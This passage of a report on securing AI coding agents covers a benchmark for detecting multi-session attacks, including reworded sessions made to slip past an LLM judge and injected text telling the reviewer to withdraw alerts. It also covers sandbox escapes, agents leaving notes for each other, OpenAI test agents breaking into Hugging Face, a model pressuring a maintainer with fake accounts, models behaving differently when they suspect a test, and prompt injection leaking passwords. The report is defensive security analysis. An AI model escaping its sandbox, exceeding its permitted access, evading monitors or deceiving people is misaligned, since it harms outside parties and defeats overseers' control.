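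In April 2026, Azarafrooz, at the company Intrinsec AI, released CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. It has two versions with 54 scenarios each, of which 26 are attacks, 14 are ordinary work and 14 are harmless work that resembles an attack. Scenarios average about 20 sessions. Each one gives the agent one of seven jobs, such as code reviewer or customer support, with written limits on what it may do, so there is a definite answer to whether somebody broke the rules.

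In the first version, the attack sessions are mixed with many harmless ones. For the second, Azarafrooz had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge each session by itself. Every attack session that Sonnet flagged went to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had up to six attempts to reword it so that it got past the judge. Opus had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses, which preserved the evidence for connecting the sessions. It got 90 of 113 sessions past the judge.

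Claude Sonnet 4.6 then looked for the attacks in three ways. In the first, it judged each session separately. In the second, it read all the messages of a scenario in a single pass. In the third, it read only up to 50 messages, which a separate program had ranked by how surprising they were.

| Method | Attacks found, original wording | Attacks found, after rewording | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
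|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All messages at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because the same method also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. Having the model read the full log didn't help much either, even though the longest log filled less than 15% of its context window. After the rewording, the model missed six attacks when it read the full log, but each still contained a session it had flagged when it read that session alone. The many innocent sessions around it apparently made the whole log seem routine.

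Azarafrooz concludes that a detector should select the important messages before a model reads them. Selecting messages caught six more of the 26 reworded attacks than using the full log. Nearly all of that advantage came from the 14 attacks in which at least one session looked wrong by itself, where selection caught 13 and the full log eight. In the other 12, the judge found nothing wrong with any single session. Selection missed half of these, catching six to the full log's five. So selection seems to help mainly by keeping a visible clue from getting lost, and was not much better at connecting sessions.

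The numbers are small, and the 95% ranges for 19 and 13 out of 26, about 54–86% and 32–68%, overlap. The scenarios are synthetic, all the models come from one company, and Azarafrooz tried only a first draft of each prompt. He reasonably advises readers to treat the results as a direction for further work.

His argument for watching prompts instead of system logs is weaker. It treats an attack as a chain in which the attacker's goal G shapes the prompts P, the prompts shape what the agent does, and the agent's actions produce the log L. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then implies that the log can't reveal more about the goal than the prompts do:

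I(G; P) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(G; P) is how much information the prompts carry about the goal. The mathematics is correct, but on a developer's machine the attacker can often bypass the prompts, as Datadog's test projects did. A malicious package can also run inside a test without the model reading it. The system log then contains evidence that the prompts lack, which fits King and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of record complement each other.

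Any detector that uses a language model to review logs also has to handle text that attackers wrote to influence the model. In some CSTM-Bench scenarios, fragments from separate sessions form an instruction to the reviewing model when they are joined into one log. In others, the attacker uses a final session to claim that everything before it was an authorised security drill and to ask the reviewer to withdraw the alert. If the reviewer agrees, the benchmark counts a missed attack. At Uber, though, most of the true but harmless alerts came from the company's own testers. A model can't tell from the log alone whether the activity was an authorised drill, so somebody has to ask the security testers.

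## Where the approaches disagree

Most companies with coding agents will use some mix of limiting what the agents can do and recording what they did, but they can't put equal effort into everything. The sharpest disagreement is over sandboxes, because a sandbox that agents could never escape would make much of the recording and threat hunting unnecessary.

### Whether a good sandbox makes close watching unnecessary

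A sandbox works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a record of a theft helps only if somebody reads it, and usually only after the theft. Anthropic argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes with approval, that credentials which never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround, or an attacker.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers what isolated agents still share. He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In one of his examples, a group of OpenAI agents ran in separate sandboxes but installed software through the same package cache. They discovered that they could leave instructions for each other in the cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did.

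Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Such a worm needs text that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the text to the next one. If email, Slack or shared documents replaced the cache, agents on separate computers could infect each other. Green says nobody has seen such a worm in the wild, although OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on injected text that copies itself.

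The repository is the obvious shared channel for coding agents. In Bao and colleagues' test, one session poisoned an AGENTS.md file and a later session followed its instructions. A sandbox that lets agents write to the project would often allow this.

Others doubt that isolation will contain the agent. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorsed a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits, which had tested whether an off-the-shelf virtual machine could contain OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model escaped often enough that the firm concluded such a machine isn't sufficient for an agent with strong hacking skills.

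Defenders of sandboxes reply that these were poor sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, argued in July that an openly available model from 2025 could make the same kind of escape from most networks. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, also sees the real problem as telling a good sandbox from a bad one.

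This is a better answer to Trail of Bits than to Green. Two agents in perfectly isolated virtual machines can still influence each other through a repository they both need for their work. A sandbox also doesn't limit what an agent does with a service it is allowed to use. CoSAI, an industry coalition, gives the example of an agent that was allowed to call a gym's booking system, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on.

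### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

Each agent had its own container, and many had no direct internet access. But the agents could install packages through an internal service that had internet access. They shared one login for this service and could all write to it, so it connected their separate sandboxes. The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting flaws they found in the service.

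OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in the package service | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw use of the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | An alert fired, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
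| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and repaired it |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed nothing |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

Supporters of close monitoring can point to three warnings before the break-in. Supporters of strict limits can reply that OpenAI had alerts and security staff, but the tests continued. Both are right, but the repair in early July counts against relying on the boundary alone. OpenAI closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

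The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but there seems to have been no rule that any agent found outside its permitted network must stop until somebody understands why it was there. Such a rule needs both a boundary to define what counts as outside and a monitor to detect when an agent crosses it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' written reasoning contained plain signs of trouble. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and considered the goal anyway. The records also help explain why the agents persisted. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% came from those 198.

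OpenAI found some of these patterns with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the incident. It also concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the incident. This may be true, but detection is easier for a monitor designed with knowledge of the incident than for one running in June, and the result provides little information about false alarms. The outside review doesn't resolve this either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

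Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. According to Elastic, a language model reviewing Hugging Face's security records first connected the scattered signals, and investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Docker, which sells container software, argues in *17,600 Actions* that thousands of plausible actions can hide the fact that an agent has strayed from its task, so a monitor has to judge sequences of actions.

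OpenAI has responded with both more isolated sandboxes and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in late September because an agent had reached an outside chatbot.

### Tests with the internet left on

The breach prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Willison reports that the search found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. Claude treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise and broke into their systems.

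Nobody had closed the boundary in this case, so good sandbox software wouldn't have helped unless somebody also checked that it was on. The mistake showed up in the records, but about three months late.

Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss automated warnings. Alderson's *AI safety vs security* quotes Anthropic's admission that reviewers sometimes treated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

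The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had deliberately set fewer limits. In July it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Moody (2026) links to the institute's report of the fake identities, and the institute says no harm resulted.

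The institute replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model's stated principles are therefore a poor substitute for a limit on what it can reach. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

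### How far these cases resemble a developer's laptop

In the main incidents, somebody had asked a model to hack something and turned off its usual safeguards. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. These conditions are very different from those of a developer asking for a bug fix.

One of the early episodes at OpenAI is more worrying because the task was ordinary. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to break into the package service to get the files. Developers also give agents tasks that can't be done as asked, such as fixing a test that depends on a server nobody mentioned.

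The laptop also has weaknesses that OpenAI's containers didn't. It often holds the developer's own logins, and a process sandbox shares the laptop's kernel. But a laptop usually runs a few agents, not a large group that can share what they discover.

In a test closer to daily use, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code in auto mode and reports success in about 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier blocked the cleanup. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and monitoring, and keeping credentials out of their reach.

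Some industry leaders now want both to observe agents and to limit them. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants contained systems "whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test".

A controlled trial could settle most of this dispute. A company could run the same coding tasks, some impossible and some with planted attacks, in the same sandbox, and have staff or an automatic rule respond to live alerts in half of the runs. If monitoring rarely prevented harm that the sandbox let through, the company could reasonably keep records for investigations and stop watching the agents closely. The trial would need several agents that share a repository, or it would miss Green's problem.

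### Who answers for harm once the user has agreed

In October 2026, the security vendor Adversa AI reported that GitHub's Copilot CLI could leak a developer's secrets after reading a single web page. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. The agent was in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without asking, and the page contained hidden instructions. The contents of a file of production passwords reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, with no sign of the leak on the screen.

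GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. That position is reasonable. Any text a model reads may influence it, and no vendor has found a complete remedy. The user also knows more than GitHub about why they opened the page, and autopilot is for people who don't want to be asked. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, vendors would have a long list of reports that no single patch could close.

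Other vendors have drawn a similar line:

| Case | What the user had agreed to | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hook that ran before Claude Code's trust prompt | Nothing | Anthropic fixed it |
| Plugin4Shell | A plugin at a reviewed version | Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it |
| Datadog's test projects | Trusting the project | No fix reported |
| Copilot CLI | Autopilot and reading a web page | GitHub doesn't treat it as a vulnerability |

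Vendors generally fix a product that acts before the user agrees, or that does something other than what the user agreed to. If the user agreed to what the product did, vendors tend to treat the risk as the user's. Most people think about running a downloaded program the same way, and this approach gives vendors a clear test for which reports to accept.

The Copilot case fits this rule badly because the outcome depended on the model, which the user didn't control. In Adversa's test, one model carried out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refused. Adversa points out that when Copilot chooses the model automatically, the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one it is. Two developers could make the same decision about the same page and only one would lose the passwords.

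Defaults further weaken the argument from choice. According to Willison, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code by late August, so a developer who never opened the settings has hardly chosen to let a classifier answer the permission prompts.

A user also can't accept a risk for somebody else. The maintainer in the UK institute's test, for example, hadn't agreed to anything. Heaton cites a worm that Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found in more than 400 npm packages. It plants hooks that run when a developer opens a project or starts an AI coding session. If an infected project goes into a shared repository, colleagues who download it may be affected by a decision they had no part in.

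Although the institute had turned off the safeguards in that case, Anthropic also faulted the model, calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Anthropic thus recognised that a risky setting doesn't excuse everything the model then does, though admitting a fault in a model isn't the same as accepting liability.

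GitHub's position is a defensible rule for sorting bug reports, but it is a weak account of who is to blame. A company can decline to call something a vulnerability and still show which model is running, avoid models that are susceptible to an attack, and ask for approval before an agent sends a password file to an unfamiliar address.

Tests could settle some of the factual disagreements. Independent researchers could repeat Adversa's test with the same page and settings on every model Copilot offers. If the choice of model explains most of the difference in results, GitHub could prevent much of the harm itself, and its argument would be much weaker. Researchers could also ask developers to pick out dangerous pages mixed in with ordinary ones. If developers did little better than chance, their consent would mean little. Contracts and courts would still have to determine who pays for the damage.

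For now, a company should assume that it will bear the loss. Heaton advises keeping production secrets off developers' machines, choosing a model instead of using automatic selection, and turning autopilot off before an agent reads unfamiliar material. Heaton's firm sells reviews of this kind, but most of the advice costs little to follow.

### Whether detailed recording is worth its cost

Anthropic could discover its April incident in July only because it still had the records. Claude Code's session files, kept for 30 days by default, would have been gone by then. Keeping prompts also matters. Elastic's hunt on a developer's Mac was inconclusive, and the developer's prompt would probably have resolved it.

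Employees have good reasons to object to full recording. A full record contains half-formed ideas, mistakes, questions people would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and perhaps private matters. The same search that finds a leaked key could show a manager who needed help with basic tasks. Elastic's staff raised no objections, but the company had chosen not to record prompts, so their response is weak evidence of how people would react to full recording.

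Uber does record prompts and the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues describe how it protects them:

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scanning removes secrets where possible | A thief finds working keys | Secrets the scanner misses, and confidential text that isn't a secret |
| Only security staff have access | Managers read employees' prompts | Misuse by security staff, or theft of their logins |
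| Records are kept for 13 months | Old conversations pile up indefinitely | More than a year of prompts at any time |
| Encryption in transit and auditable storage | Somebody intercepts or copies records unnoticed | A thief who uses a valid login |
| Legal, privacy and risk review before deployment | The company collects data unlawfully | Later changes in how it uses the data |

These are sensible measures, and restricting access probably protects employees the most. But thirteen months is a long time to keep sessions. At the paper's figure of 10,000 sessions a day, the store would hold about four million, and a single break-in could expose the work of thousands of people. Li and colleagues don't report how many secrets the scanner misses.

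Removing secrets also makes leaks harder to investigate. If a key leaks, an analyst will want to know which sessions contained it, but can't find out if a scanner has deleted it. A company could instead replace each secret with a keyed fingerprint, a code computed from the secret and a second key stored elsewhere. The same secret always gives the same code, so analysts could search for a leaked secret's code without the company storing the secret itself.

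Like the central store, the files agents leave on a developer's own computer are worth stealing. SpecterOps found them valuable even when they contain no credentials. They record in one place the developer's current projects, the systems they connect to, and what the agent may do without asking, which an intruder would otherwise have to collect from many programs. Security teams pay less attention to these files than to browser data and command histories, though the files are often easier to read.

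A company that decides against central recording still has a store of prompts on every laptop. That store is less well protected than a central one, since any program running under the developer's account can usually read it. This weakens the privacy case against central recording but doesn't remove it, because an employer can't easily browse files that stay on the laptop.

SpecterOps recommends that defenders start by listing where these files are and who can open them, without reading their contents. The next step is to watch for programs that read them, which works differently on each system:

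- On Linux, the monitoring tool osquery can report when a program opens a file, but the volume of events can be high.
- On macOS, osquery's standard file events cover changes, not reads. A version that uses Apple's Endpoint Security gives more detail and links file activity to the program behind it.
- On Windows, the built-in security log can record reads of chosen folders once an administrator turns on auditing for them. This fills a gap that Sysmon leaves.

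The AI providers also offer companies feeds of account activity. An intruder on the laptop can't easily alter these, so they are a useful check on the local records.

A company that copies sessions to a protected store could also delete the local files sooner. Uber's sensor runs every hour, so keeping the files for a week would allow for many failed runs. Developers might be unable to return to older sessions, which some would resent.

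A company could take a middle course between Uber's approach and Elastic's by letting analysts search commands, file names and times freely but keeping the prompts locked. An analyst could open a particular session's prompts only if an alert justified it and a second person approved. This would protect employees from casual browsing and still let an analyst find out what the developer asked for. The drawback is that a detector like Uber's has to read the prompts of every session, so the company would have to let software read prompts that its staff could not.

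Companies could measure both the benefit and the risk of keeping full prompts. To test the benefit, analysts could judge a sample of past alerts from the commands and file names alone, then judge the same alerts again after reading the prompts. If their verdicts seldom changed, the company would have little reason to keep full prompts for a year. To test the risk, the security team could plant fake credentials in ordinary sessions and count how many the scanner misses.
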